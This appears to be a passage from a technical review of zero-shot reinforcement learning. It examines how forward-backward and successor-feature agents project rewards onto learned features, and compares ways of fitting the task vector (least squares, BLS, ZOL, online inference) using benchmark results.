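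The usual Laplacian eigenfunctions and the $B$ of an FB agent generally differ from the best features. Laplacian methods combine the forward and reversed dynamics before taking the inverse, and the order matters unless the agent can undo each step as easily as it takes it. A moving body can't do that, because it would have to reverse its velocity in a single action. Ollivier still considers these two methods closer to the optimum than the other existing ones, and suggests that this may explain why they work well in practice.

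Another of his results, Proposition 6, shows why a small average residual is a poor criterion for choosing features. The Bellman gap of a Q-function is the amount by which it fails to satisfy the recursion between one step and the next. The successor-feature estimate satisfies this recursion exactly for the projected reward, so its gap for the supplied reward is the residual. For white-noise rewards or random goals, the average squared gap is the number of state-action pairs minus $d$, whichever $d$ independent features are used. Choosing a different set of $d$ features therefore can't make the residual smaller on average over such rewards, but it can move the residual to where it does less harm.

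Touati and Ollivier's appendix uses the same distinction in a version of FB. They add to $F^\top B$ a term that can be arbitrarily complex but doesn't depend on the action. The $d$ features then only have to represent differences between actions, and the optimality proof still holds when the match is exact.

The theory uses only the successor features of $\pi_0$. For large $T$, maximising the penalised return amounts to one small improvement step from $\pi_0$. Trained zero-shot agents move much further from their data than this, and Ollivier says it is unclear how far the approximation holds in practice. He also gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features.

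### When the best features become narrow

Without the penalty for leaving the reference policy, the best features can keep completely different parts of the reward. Ollivier's companion paper on the zero-shot loss considers an agent that can reach any state and stay there, with $\gamma$ close to 1 and a single feature. If rewards come from a Gaussian prior, the best feature has a large positive value at one state, a large negative value at another, and is zero everywhere else. The agent compares the rewards at those two states and goes to the better one.

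A clock face where each of the 12 hours has an independent reward with standard deviation 1 shows why this works. Ignoring travel time, an agent that compares the rewards at two hours and goes to the better one earns 0.56 per step on average. An agent whose feature is a one-cycle wave goes to either the peak or the trough and earns 0.33, because the wave carries a little information about every hour but the agent can stay at only one. An agent that knew all 12 rewards would earn 1.63.

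The narrow feature is best for the average reward under this prior, but it is useless for many tasks a person might set, because a reward at any of the other ten hours has no effect on it. The two one-cycle waves, by contrast, are enough to reach any single hour.

Under a prior that favours smooth rewards, the best feature is still zero at all but two states. Nearby states have similar rewards under this prior, so the feature compares two distant ones. With sparse goals, the feature must instead respond to a reward anywhere, and even the plain state coordinates can be enough to identify the goal. Smoother rewards may therefore lead to less smooth features.

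Ollivier describes the training as "rich-get-richer" because policies visit places where a feature is large, and the update then makes the feature larger there. He suggests training on a mixture of priors, penalising variation in return across tasks, or regularising the features, but he doesn't know how far a mixture would help. Both of his papers consider white-noise rewards. The resulting features depend on more than the rewards, since they are slow waves for a far-sighted agent that must stay close to the data and isolated spikes for one that may go anywhere.

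### Ten ways to learn features, and FB

The broadest comparison of learned features is still by Touati and colleagues, who tested FB and ten successor-feature methods on 13 tasks: reaching 20 goals in a maze, and making a simulated walker, cheetah and four-legged robot stand, walk, run, jump or flip. They repeated most tests on three datasets from different exploration methods, with ten random seeds each. The maze agents had 100 features and the others had 50. They scored each method relative to TD3, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the same data.

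The methods differed in what they required of the features:

- An autoencoder had to reconstruct the state from them. Other predictive methods had to predict the next state, its features, or the action between two states.
- The Laplacian method kept the features of successive states close together and the different features uncorrelated, which makes them slow by design.
- Two methods learned a low-rank model, one of the next step and the other of the exploration policy's long-term future. A contrastive method pulled together states from nearby points on the same trajectory and pushed others apart.
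- APS chose features that made the agent's behaviours distinguishable. The baseline was a random network without any feature training.

Averaged over all tasks and datasets, FB reached 81% of the TD3 score and the Laplacian method 74%. These were the only two methods that performed consistently well. The others depended on the environment:

| Environment | Methods that did well |
|---|---|
| Maze | FB, Laplacian, low-rank model of the next step |
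| Walker and cheetah | FB, Laplacian, next-state prediction, action prediction, low-rank model of the long-term future |
| Four-legged robot | Many methods, including random features |

The encoder-based methods failed in the maze because weighted sums of position coordinates cannot single out a goal. The walker and cheetah tasks are easier for these methods, probably because their rewards depend on speed and posture, which a good description of the state already contains. Random features succeeded on the four-legged robot, which suggests that its tasks are a poor test of feature quality.

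The results support slow features but do not prove that slowness is what matters. The contrastive method also approximately finds the main patterns of a successor measure, but its scores were inconsistent. Touati and colleagues suspected that its random pairs of states made training noisy, so they added the low-rank model of the long-term future. That model did well on the walker and cheetah but not in the maze. How a method learns its features therefore mattered, as well as which features it aims for. All the simulated environments were deterministic, and none of the 13 tasks had a small forbidden region.

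Later work has mostly changed the training objective. TD-JEPA, the 2025 method from which Sparse-TD-JEPA takes its name, predicts learned features of the states a policy will visit. It uses separate encoders for the current state and for the features that express rewards. Its theory also relates the features to a low-rank factorisation of long-term dynamics, so the argument for slow patterns probably applies to it too, although that is an inference.

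Sun and colleagues examined agents trained from camera images and found, using attention maps, that the networks often focused on parts of the picture unrelated to the body's movement. With random task vectors, the walker's movements were also less varied than when it received joint readings. They trained the image encoder separately to predict the next representation and the action, both from the full image and from the pixels that most affected the predicted value. Their evidence that images leave the base features nearly intact comes only from the standing task. Standing has a simple reward, so the test does not show whether features learned from images would preserve a small or rare reward.

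### Combined conditions and missing variables

People often write rewards that require several conditions at once, such as standing at the table while holding a cup. Suppose an agent has a constant feature and one feature for each of two conditions, but no feature for their combination. Each condition holds independently in half of the data. If the reward is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, its projection is 0.75 when both hold, 0.25 when only one does and −0.25 when neither does.

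The agent therefore gets partial credit for meeting only one condition. This is harmless if it can easily meet both, since the projected reward is still highest there. It is more serious when the reward penalises a dangerous combination, such as moving fast near a person. The features turn this into separate penalties for moving fast anywhere and for being near a person at any speed. A robot that should slowly hand someone a cup would be penalised for approaching. If the reward is for meeting exactly one of the two conditions, the projection is 0.5 everywhere and contains no information about the task.

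Low-rank training tends to drop the feature for a combination of conditions before the features for the single conditions. Suppose two conditions change independently and the pattern for each shrinks to 90% of its size at each step. The pattern for their combination is the product of the two, so it shrinks to 81%. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the successor measure multiplies the single patterns by 5.3 and the product by 3.7. For a product of five such patterns, the factor falls to 2.1. Standard locomotion rewards multiply a posture term by a speed term, so the benchmarks test such combinations indirectly, but they do not isolate the effect.

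A variable that the features leave out altogether has a more predictable fate. One example is the Ms. Pac-Man agent whose $B$ received only the player's position. In FetchReach, Touati and Ollivier likewise gave $B$ only the gripper's position, although the full state also includes joint positions and velocities. Suppose the reward $r$ also depends on something that $B$ does not receive. With $g$ for the part that $B$ receives,

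$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[B(g)\,r] = \mathbb{E}_\rho\big[B(g)\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid g]\big].$$

The task vector is the same as if the user had supplied the average reward for each value of $g$. A user who rewards Ms. Pac-Man for keeping away from monsters would get an agent that prefers positions where monsters were rarely nearby in the data, wherever the monsters are now. $F$ still receives the whole screen, and the agent learns to avoid monsters on the way to a goal because being caught ends the episode. But it cannot follow an instruction about monsters as such, and adding more features to $B$ would not change this.

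The table summarises what happens to each type of reward component and how well established it is.

| Reward component | What happens to it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly over many steps | A few features preserve it well, although a constant part has no use for choosing actions | Calculated for the random walk; inferred for trained agents, with support from benchmark scores |
| Single goal | It becomes a broad peak; the route is often right, but the agent may stop beside the goal | Experiment with FB in the maze; proved optimal for two wave features on a ring |
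| Small forbidden region | The penalty spreads to nearby states, and may move the agent's destination | Calculated for the clock face and inferred elsewhere; FB experiments show successful paths but no failure rates |
| Several conditions at once | The agent gets partial credit or blame for each condition | Calculated for independent conditions; no experiment isolates it |
| Variable absent from the features | The average reward given the remaining variables takes its place | Proved |

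## How the task vector is fitted, and alternatives to least squares

An agent's features limit which rewards it can express. Which of those rewards it pursues also depends on which states someone labels and how much each error counts in the fit. The agent can therefore miss the right policy even when its family of policies contains the right one.

Suppose the corridor agent has the features 1, $x$ and $x^2$, and cell 4 again has 1% of the data. The family now includes a policy that walks to cell 3 and stops, because $-(x-3)^2$ was one of the agent's training rewards. For the original reward, least squares fits the values −0.12, 1.19, 2.12, 2.65 and 2.81 in cells 0 to 4. The curve is still highest in cell 4, the penalised cell, so the agent still walks there. With the same features and policies but 2% of the data in cell 4, the curve would peak in cell 3 and the agent would stop in the right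 place. At 4%, the curve would peak in cell 2.

### How the labels shape the fit

Least squares counts every labelled state equally, so common states outweigh rare ones. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, illustrate this with an FB agent that moves around a ring, with most of its data near the central hole. They gave it three rewards, shaped like a square, two circles and a cross. The usual task vector produced smooth blurs that mostly reflected where the data were dense. Another task vector, with the same features, reproduced the shapes much more sharply. They conclude that the representation was good enough and the problem was how the task vector was inferred, although the evidence here is a set of heat maps from one toy environment.

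With few labels, chance also affects the agent's behaviour. If the quadratic corridor agent gets 100 labels, its behaviour depends on how many fall in cell 4. With none or one, it walks to cell 4. With two or three, which happens about a quarter of the time, it stops in cell 3. With 10,000 labels, chance has little effect because the share in cell 4 is almost always close to 1%, but the bias remains and the agent goes to the wrong cell more than 99% of the time.

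Labels also matter when the reward lies in the span of the features. Adding a feature that is 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere lets the corridor agent represent the reward exactly. But a batch of 100 labels has a 37% chance of missing cell 4, in which case the labels don't determine that feature's weight. The usual convention of preferring small weights sets it to zero, so the agent walks to cell 4 even though the fit on the batch is perfect.

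The more features there are, the more labels the regression needs. If the residual behaves like random noise, fitting $d$ weights to $N$ labels increases the mean squared residual by a factor of about $1 + d/N$. With 50 features and 10,000 labels, the increase is only 0.5%. Features that nearly duplicate each other can cause a much worse problem, because very different weights then fit the labels almost equally well. These weights may give nearly the same fitted reward, but the policy network receives $z$ itself, and it may never have trained on anything like the $z$ that the regression produces.

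### Labels from a different distribution

If the labelled states are not drawn from $\rho$, a successor-feature agent still finds the right weights for a reward inside the span of its features. FB may not, because the regression built into $F$ assumes labelled states drawn from $\rho$.

Two corridor agents use the features 1 and $x$ and were pretrained on uniform data. The user wants them to go right and supplies the reward $x$, but labels only cells 0, 1 and 2. The successor-feature agent fits a slope of 1 and goes right. The FB agent computes $z = (1, 1.67)$. The policy for this $z$ maximizes a reward with a slope of −0.17, so the agent goes left.

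FB can fix this by first running the regression on the labelled states, then multiplying the resulting weights by $\mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^\top]$, which needs no labels. This gives the correct task vector only for rewards in the span of $B$.

In published tests, the labels usually come from the pretraining data. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 labelled states, except in the maze, where they set $z$ directly from the known goal. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2024) also allows at most 10,000, and averages over the labelled set as a stand-in for $\rho$. Tu and colleagues use 10,000 for most benchmarks and 50,000 for the humanoid. These samples are more than enough to estimate 50 or 100 weights, but they are small for finding rare states. A state that makes up one millionth of the data has a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 labels and a 5%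 chance among 50,000.

### Reweighting in humanoid models

Tirinzoni and colleagues describe inference in Meta Motivo as the plain average of reward times $B$. On the model's reward tasks, however, users of the model follow a different recipe. Asadulaev and colleagues say that it infers $z$ by weighted regression, and Tu and colleagues, who credit the recipe to Tirinzoni's group, write it as

$$z \propto \mathbb{E}_\rho\big[e^{10\,r(s)}\,B(s)\,r(s)\big].$$

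For rewards between 0 and 1, a state with reward 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of a state with reward 0. Rare high-reward states can then outweigh many mediocre ones.

The formula is also the plain FB average for a different reward, $r\,e^{10r}$. The agent therefore projects a transformed version of the supplied reward, and the transformation can change which behaviour is best. Suppose one pose earns 0.9 at every step, while a movement earns 1 for 40% of the time and 0 otherwise. The pose is clearly better under the supplied reward, but the movement is better under the transformed one, where 0.9 is worth only a third as much as 1. A penalty of −1 has nearly half a billion times less weight than a reward of 1, so adding such a penalty would have almost no effect.

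On the humanoid benchmark, the transformation nevertheless helps a lot. Tu and colleagues tested five published versions of the model, pretrained with different random seeds, on the 45 reward tasks. Relative to an expert, ordinary least squares scored 0.50 and the weighted average 0.61. Averaging $B$ over the highest-reward states, without otherwise using the reward values, did equally well. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore seems to come from identifying the best states, and little from knowing how good the others are.

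### The BLS algorithm

Tu and colleagues base their method, BLS (for "beyond least squares"), on a similar idea. Their bound on the lost return depends partly on how often the optimal policy visits each state, which is unknown at test time, so they need a substitute. They observe that optimal policies tend to spend more time in high-reward states, and that rewards which rank states similarly tend to produce similar behaviour. BLS therefore searches for a task vector that separates high-reward states from low-reward ones while staying fairly close to the least-squares fit.

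The procedure uses only labelled states and leaves the features and policies alone:

1. Split the labelled states into a high-reward set $G$ and a low-reward set $N$. For tasks with a sparse reward, $G$ contains the states with the maximum reward. For dense rewards, which vary across most states, it contains the top 5%.
2. Compute the ordinary least-squares vector $\hat z$ and start from there.
3. Take 500 gradient steps to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{sm}(z) + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z)$, rescaling $z$ to length 1 after each step.

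The soft-margin loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{sm}(z) = \log\sum_{s\in G} e^{-\phi(s)^\top z} + \log\sum_{s\in N} e^{\phi(s)^\top z}.$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth version of a maximum, so the first term is large if any state in $G$ has a low fitted reward, and the second is large if any state in $N$ has a high one. Reducing their sum widens the gap between the lowest-scoring states in $G$ and the highest-scoring states in $N$. A hard maximum would involve only one pair of states at a time and would be difficult to optimise with gradients. In the experiments, Tu and colleagues also divide the fitted rewards by their standard deviation under the starting vector.

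The other term keeps the fitted reward close to the original fit:

$$\mathcal{R}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s)^\top z - \phi(s)^\top \hat z)^2\big].$$

By Pythagoras' theorem, this equals the amount by which the mean squared residual exceeds its minimum, so $\lambda$ is the penalty BLS applies per unit of extra mean squared residual. The penalty applies to fitted rewards, not task vectors, so if two features are nearly duplicates, $z$ can change a lot with almost no increase in the penalty.

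This helps with rare rewards because the gradient of the soft-margin loss pushes the states in $G$ up with the same total weight as it pushes the states in $N$ down, however few states $G$ contains. If $G$ is 5% of the labels, each of its states gets, on average, 19 times the weight of a state in $N$.

Rare penalties get no such help, because they belong to $N$ with the ordinary states. Within $N$, the pull on a group of states is proportional to its size times the exponential of its fitted reward. In the quadratic corridor, cell 4 has 1/25 as much data as cell 2, so its fitted reward would have to be 3.2 standard deviations higher to get the same pull, but it is only 0.7 higher. With a strong trust region, BLS mainly pushes cell 2 down and cell 3 up, which steepens the curve and puts the penalised cell further ahead. Only a very small $\lambda$ would let the fitted rewards spread far enough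 for cell 4 to matter. The benchmarks do not test this case separately.

### What a better fit recovered

The main test is OGBench, a set of simulated tasks with sparse rewards in which a four-legged robot crosses mazes and a robot arm moves cubes, arranges a scene or solves a puzzle. Tu and colleagues pretrained five kinds of agent and compared the two fits on each, with three random seeds. One of the five, ICVF, learns its features from recorded behaviour by modelling the intentions behind it.

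| Average success on OGBench | Laplacian | ICVF | HILP | FB | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State observations, OLS | 13.0% | 25.8% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 32.6% |
| State observations, BLS | 18.0% | 28.3% | 39.1% | 44.8% | 45.3% |
| Camera images, OLS | 24.5% | 23.2% | 33.4% | 37.5% | 35.7% |
| Camera images, BLS | 30.3% | 23.3% | 39.4% | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Success at moving a single cube rose from 20% to 56% with TD-JEPA, while success in one of the large mazes fell from 52% to 46% with FB. In the hardest maze with camera images, success was essentially zero whichever fit the agents used, so either no better task vector existed or BLS could not find it.

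A HILP agent trained to reach goals, and told the goal explicitly, succeeded 37.7% of the time, about the same as HILP with BLS. ReLA and LoLA, which adjust $z$ using rewards collected in the environment, had 20 labelled episodes per task and averaged 20.8% and 27.7% over the five representations. Least squares averaged 28.7% and BLS 35.1%, so on these tasks adjusting $z$ through interaction did worse on average than leaving it unchanged. Sparse rewards are a plausible reason, since an agent that rarely succeeds has little to learn from in 20 episodes.

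Gains were smaller with dense rewards. On the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), which includes the walker, cheetah and four-legged robot, BLS raised the return, averaged over four representations, on 18 of 20 tasks. The mean return rose from 563 to 619, but nearly three quarters of that gain came from the eight point-mass tasks, and the improvement on the other 12 was about 4%. With FB alone, BLS raised the return on only 10 of the 20 tasks.

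On HumEnv, the humanoid benchmark, it beat least squares on 42 of 45 tasks, with the largest gains on crawling and raising the arms. But least squares is a weak baseline there, given how much the exponential reweighting already helps. Over the five published models, BLS scored 0.65 when it started from least squares, modestly above the weighted average's 0.61, and 0.70 when it started from the weighted average.

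The extra computation takes at most 1.4 seconds per task on a single graphics card. Choosing $\lambda$ takes more care, because small values work better for sparse rewards and large values for dense ones. On OGBench, the values range from 0.3 to 20 depending on the representation and observation type. For dense rewards, Tu and colleagues instead choose $\lambda$ so that the new vector stays at an angle of about 18 degrees from the old one. The cutoff for $G$ matters less. With TD-JEPA on DMC, every cutoff from the top 1% to the top 50% gave an average gain.

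### How much of the loss comes from the fit

The clearest evidence on this comes from one medium-sized maze, where Tu and colleagues trained HILP with different numbers of features and kept the number of labels fixed.

| Number of features $d$ | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with OLS | 70.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.0% |
| Success with BLS | 84.7% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

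At $d = 500$, both rows use the same features and the same policies. The family contained policies that reached the goal about 80% of the time, but least squares selected ones that reached it 9% of the time. Part of the return that zero-shot agents lose is therefore due to how the task vector is fitted, not to the span of the features.

The reason least squares collapses is less clear. Tu and colleagues say only that a larger dimension does not guarantee a better representation. Ordinary sampling noise is probably too small to explain it, since fitting 500 weights to their usual 10,000 labels would add only about 5% to the mean squared residual. Near-duplicate features seem a likelier cause, though nobody has tested this. Their weights can become large and unusual while the fitted reward hardly changes. That would also explain why BLS recovers so much, since it can freely adjust those weights.

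A test in which the humanoid had to reach 50 target poses supports the same conclusion about the fit. When Tu and colleagues turned closeness to the pose into a reward and fitted the task vector by least squares, the success rate was 14%. When they skipped the reward and used $B$ at the target pose as the task vector, the same agents succeeded 50% of the time, and BLS raised this only to 52%.

These comparisons put a lower limit on how much performance the fit loses, because there may be better task vectors that BLS does not find. They do not measure how much loss would remain with the best possible $z$. The maze result also covers only one representation and one kind of sparse task, and the advantage was much smaller in the DMC locomotion tasks.

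### A ranking is also a proxy

Like least squares, BLS replaces the supplied reward with a weighted sum of features, but it chooses the weights for a different purpose. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the soft-margin loss is an empirical surrogate. Their claim that similar rankings produce similar behaviour comes from observation in practice, and they do not prove it.

Exceptions are easy to find. Suppose an agent can stay in a room that earns $m$ per step, or alternate between rooms that earn 1 and 0. Alternating earns about 0.5 per step, so staying is better if $m = 0.9$ and worse if $m = 0.1$, but the three rooms rank in the same order for both values of $m$. If $G$ contains only the best room, the soft-margin loss is identical for the two tasks, and only the trust region keeps any information about $m$.

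That loss also does not distinguish a state worth 0 from one with a penalty of 1,000, because both are in $N$. It favours states in $G$ over all others, which suits a task like reaching a goal. For a task that mostly involves avoiding something, the new substitute may be further from what the user intended than the old one.

### Reweighting towards the states a policy visits

Asadulaev and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. Their method, ZOL (zero-shot off-policy learning), searches for the $z$ whose policy has the highest estimated return, using only stored data. To make that estimate, it reweights each stored state by the ratio between how often the policy visits it and how often it occurs in the data. An FB agent already contains an approximation of this ratio:

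$$w_z(s) = \frac{d^{\pi_z}(s)}{\rho(s)} \approx (1-\gamma)\,W_z^\top B(s), \qquad W_z = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[F(s_0,a_0,z)\big],$$

where $W_z$ averages $F$ over starting states, with $a_0$ the policy's first action. ZOL starts from the ordinary FB task vector and adjusts it by gradient ascent to increase $\mathbb{E}_\rho[w_z(s)\,(r(s)-\bar r)]$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Penalties discourage extreme weights and large moves away from the starting vector.

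The objective uses the labels directly, so ZOL does not formally assume a linear reward. But its weights are approximately linear in $B$, which has almost the same effect. Inserting the approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[w_z\,r] \approx (1-\gamma)\,W_z^\top\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[B\,r].$$

The reward enters only through $\mathbb{E}_\rho[Br]$, the task vector that FB would have used anyway, so the residual drops out again. With perfectly trained policies, the best $z$ for this objective would be the one that ZOL started from, so any improvement must come from something else. One possibility is imperfect training, which may leave a better $z$ nearby. Another is that the implementation passes the weights through a function that keeps them positive, then rescales and clips them. The weights are then no longer linear in $B$, so the residual can have some influence.

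Asadulaev and colleagues report that ZOL raised FB's average return from 593 to 627 on 16 DMC tasks, and its success rate from 45% to 47% on eight OGBench tasks. Tu and colleagues ran ZOL on the same eight OGBench tasks and a ninth, arranging a scene. Their FB baseline also averaged 45% on the original eight, but ZOL averaged 41%. ZOL did much better than least squares on the ninth task (34% against 8%) but considerably worse in three of the five mazes. So the benefit on OGBench is not yet reliable.

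Asadulaev and colleagues also found that more optimisation steps slightly reduced performance, which they attribute to over-optimising the objective. The estimated return only approximates the real return, and a longer search has more chances to exploit its errors. They acknowledge that ZOL inherits the biases of the learned representation.

### Finding the task by acting

All these methods need someone to label stored states with rewards, and Ollivier notes that the zero-shot setting does not allow learning from further observations of the reward. This is a problem when the reward comes from a person's reactions, or when judging success from a camera image takes a lot of effort.

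OpTI-BFM, which Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, propose, infers $z$ while the agent acts. At each step the agent observes a reward and updates a regression on the states it has visited. The regression also yields a region of task vectors that remain compatible with the observed rewards. The agent then chooses

$$z_t \in \arg\max_z\; \psi(s_t,z)^\top \hat z_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\sqrt{\psi(s_t,z)^\top V_{t-1}^{-1}\,\psi(s_t,z)}.$$

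The first term is the return predicted from the current estimate $\hat z_{t-1}$. The second is a bonus for policies whose future features the agent has rarely observed. The matrix $V$ records which combinations of features the agent has seen, and $\beta_t$ sets the size of the bonus. In practice, the agent scores 128 random candidates from the plausible region and takes the best.

Rupf and colleagues prove that the total reward lost over $n$ episodes by not knowing the right $z$ grows roughly as $d\sqrt{n}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof covers a version of the method that changes $z$ only between episodes. It assumes perfectly trained successor features and a reward that, apart from random noise, lies in the span of the features.

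They tested the method with FB on 12 locomotion tasks. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched the return of a least-squares task vector computed from 50,000 labelled states. Because the comparison uses the usual projection as its standard, this result shows that the agent can find that projection with far fewer labels, but not that the projection is close to the supplied reward.

If the reward lies outside the span, collecting labels in this way also changes the substitute, because the labels come from the states the agent visits. This can correct a bad mistake, since an agent that enters a penalised state soon has several labels from it. Suppose the quadratic corridor agent has visited each cell once. Its fitted curve peaks in cell 2, so without an exploration bonus it stays there and earns 2 per step, which is much better than −1 but less than the 3 it could earn in an adjacent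 cell. No number of further labels from cell 2 will move the peak.

Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, develop a very similar method, also with a linear reward, and test it on a 9 by 9 grid as a proof of concept. They regard it as an advantage that exploration follows the features, so an agent whose features describe position but not speed has no need to try different speeds. This saves effort if the reward depends only on position, but if it also depends on speed, the agent can become certain of its task vector without ever looking for the part of the reward that its features leave out.

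## Richer reward encodings and correction at test time

Improving the fit only changes the weights on the same base features. To pursue the part of the reward that no weighted sum of those features can represent, an agent needs either another way to encode the reward or feedback from the true reward.

### Features that depend on the task

FB blurs rewards because one fixed set of features has to cover the whole environment. Suppose an agent already knows that the reward lies in the top-left corner of a map. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2025), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, argue that it should then describe the reward with features that are more detailed in that corner. They split the task vector into blocks and compute the blocks in order:

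1. The first block is an ordinary FB average, $z_1 = \mathbb{E}_\rho[r(s)\,B_1(s)]$.
2. The second block uses features that depend on the first, $z_2 = \mathbb{E}_\rho[r(s)\,B_2(s,z_1)]$.
3. Each later block uses features that depend on all the blocks before it.

Features of this kind are called auto-regressive. Computing $z$ takes a few extra passes through the network for $B$, with no search or further training. Pretraining models the successor measure as $F(s,a,z)^\top B(x,z)$ instead of $F(s,a,z)^\top B(x)$.

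On the 12-hour clock face, the first block could hold a constant and the two one-cycle waves. If the reward is at a single hour, its coefficients on these three features determine which hour. The second block could then use three features that mark that hour and its two neighbours. Six numbers would encode any single-hour reward exactly, although no six fixed features can represent all 12 of these rewards.

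The scheme works less well when the coarse description is misleading. Rewards at two opposite hours cancel in the one-cycle waves, so all six opposite pairs have the same first block. The second block must then use the same three features for every pair, and these cannot represent all six. In the earlier task with a goal at three o'clock and a penalty of 5 at one o'clock, the coarse wave peaks near seven o'clock. A second block that focused on the peak would describe three hours with no reward.

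The agent still pursues a projected reward. For any fixed $z$, the earlier derivation of FB's implicit reward goes through with $B(x,z)$ in place of $B(x)$:

$$\hat r(x) = B(x,z)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[B(\cdot,z)B(\cdot,z)^\top\big]^{-1} z.$$

This is the least-squares projection of the supplied reward onto the features that $z$ selects. Over all tasks, the projected rewards now form a curved $d$-dimensional surface instead of a flat one. But for a fixed $z$, $z = \mathbb{E}_\rho[r\,B(\cdot,z)]$ is a set of $d$ linear equations in $r$, so in an environment with $n$ states, the rewards that share a code still form a flat space of $n-d$ dimensions if the selected features are linearly independent. The set of functions that a user can add to the reward without changing the agent's behaviour now depends on the task, but it has the same dimension as before.

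Cetin and colleagues prove two results about the method. Theorem 3.2 extends the FB guarantee that the selected policy is optimal for any reward if the match with the successor measure is exact. This condition is almost as demanding as it was for FB. In the five-cell corridor, the table of discounted visits has rank five under every policy, so an exact match needs at least five features whether or not they depend on $z$.

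Theorem B.3 states that two blocks can approximate any continuous encoding of rewards that maps the zero reward to zero. In the proof, the first block has one coordinate per state and copies the whole reward, so the theorem does not show that a short code can preserve the reward.

A better argument for the method applies when the agent is far-sighted. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, a policy's successor measure comes to depend mostly on where the policy spends its time in the long run, and hardly at all on the starting state. A single feature could describe that long-run distribution if each policy could have its own feature. Ordinary FB instead has to build every policy's distribution from the same $d$ features.

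### What the new encoding added to performance

Cetin and colleagues also changed how FB trains its policies. They used advantage weighting, which trains the policy to imitate recorded actions and gives more weight to those with above-average predicted value. This helps when the data come from a few purposeful behaviours, because the usual training can then overrate actions absent from the data. Advantage weighting does not change how the agent encodes a reward, so its effect has to be separated from that of the auto-regressive features.

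The table shows average returns over five training runs. The arm must reach one of eight target positions. The other rows cover locomotion tasks that were not used to collect the data.

| | FB | FB with advantage weighting | With 4 auto-regressive blocks added | With 8 blocks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, $d=64$ | 31.4 | 47.2 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Arm, $d=128$ | 33.3 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 71.8 |
| Arm, $d=256$ | 30.1 | 49.5 | 82.9 | 80.9 |
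| Cheetah | 541 | 661 | 683 | 693 |
| Four-legged robot | 268 | 539 | 632 | 581 |
| Walker | 397 | 609 | 661 | 646 |
| Humanoid | 58 | 436 | 435 | 426 |

On the arm, advantage weighting more than doubled the return at $d=128$, and four auto-regressive blocks added another 14%. The gain was much larger at $d=256$, mostly because the version with fixed features got worse there. Blurring should harm tasks like reaching an exact position, so a gain on the arm fits the theory.

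The locomotion gains are smaller and uneven. About 90% of the walker's improvement with four blocks came from one task, pulling its trunk upright with its feet on the ground, and the humanoid did not improve. On tasks that had contributed to the data, four blocks changed the averages by less than 3%.

The cleanest test used data from undirected exploration, where advantage weighting hurts performance overall, so Cetin and colleagues added the auto-regressive features to plain FB. The average return over 24 tasks for the walker, cheetah and four-legged robot fell from 537 to 526 with four blocks and to 479 with eight. On nine locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark of recorded data, advantage weighting raised the summed score from 201 to 696. The further increase to 720 with auto-regressive features was within the margin of error.

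Cetin and colleagues call the effect "relatively modest" and suggest that something other than expressivity limits performance on these tasks, perhaps poor exploration or the simplicity of the environments. Training is also noisier, because every transition in a batch shares one $z$. The results therefore don't show how much a richer code would help with the rewards that fixed features are most likely to miss, such as those with small forbidden regions. The humanoid followed rewards that multiply several conditions, such as standing still and upright with only the left hand raised, but the published examples have no scores and no comparison with plain FB.

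### Learned encoders and the limits of any short code

Another approach replaces the regression with a network trained to encode the reward. Frans and colleagues proposed this method, functional reward encoding, in 2024, and Di Ventura and colleagues describe it as follows. The encoder is a transformer that maps an unordered set of reward-labeled states to a vector $z$. It is trained together with a decoder on three kinds of random rewards: reaching a goal, linear functions of the state, and the outputs of random neural networks. The encoder is then frozen, and an ordinary offline reinforcement-learning method trains a policy $\pi(\cdot,z)$ on many rewards from the same mixture.

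The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of features, but the policy still optimises a substitute for it. Many training rewards can produce nearly the same $z$, and the policy for that $z$ is trained on all of them. By Ollivier's argument, which holds for any way of computing $z$, the best policy for that $z$ maximises the average of these rewards. The average depends on the mixture of random rewards used in training and, as Cetin and colleagues note, does not depend on the environment's dynamics. The encoder also receives only a sample of labelled states, so a rare penalty can be absent from its input.

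Published comparisons with FB do not settle whether the nonlinear code helps. Frans and colleagues reported poor results for FB on D4RL, but Cetin and colleagues attribute those results to how FB trained its policies.

Theorem 6.5 of Di Ventura and colleagues covers methods of this type, which learn optimal values directly from a code. Let $f(r)$ be the code of a reward $r$, and $\tilde Q_{f(r)}$ the learned value function for that code. Then

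$$\|Q^*_r - \tilde Q_{f(r)}\|_\infty \le \inf_{\tilde r:\, f(\tilde r) = f(r)} \Big(\frac{\|r-\tilde r\|}{1-\gamma} + \|Q^*_{\tilde r} - \tilde Q_{f(r)}\|\Big).$$

The bound compares $r$ with every reward $\tilde r$ that has the same code and keeps the best result. It does not prove that different rewards share a code, but Di Ventura and colleagues add in a remark that compressing rewards generally forces several onto one code, and that a single learned function cannot match the optimal values of all of them. If two rewards share a code, the triangle inequality implies that the learned values are wrong for at least one of them by at least half the distance between their optimal values.

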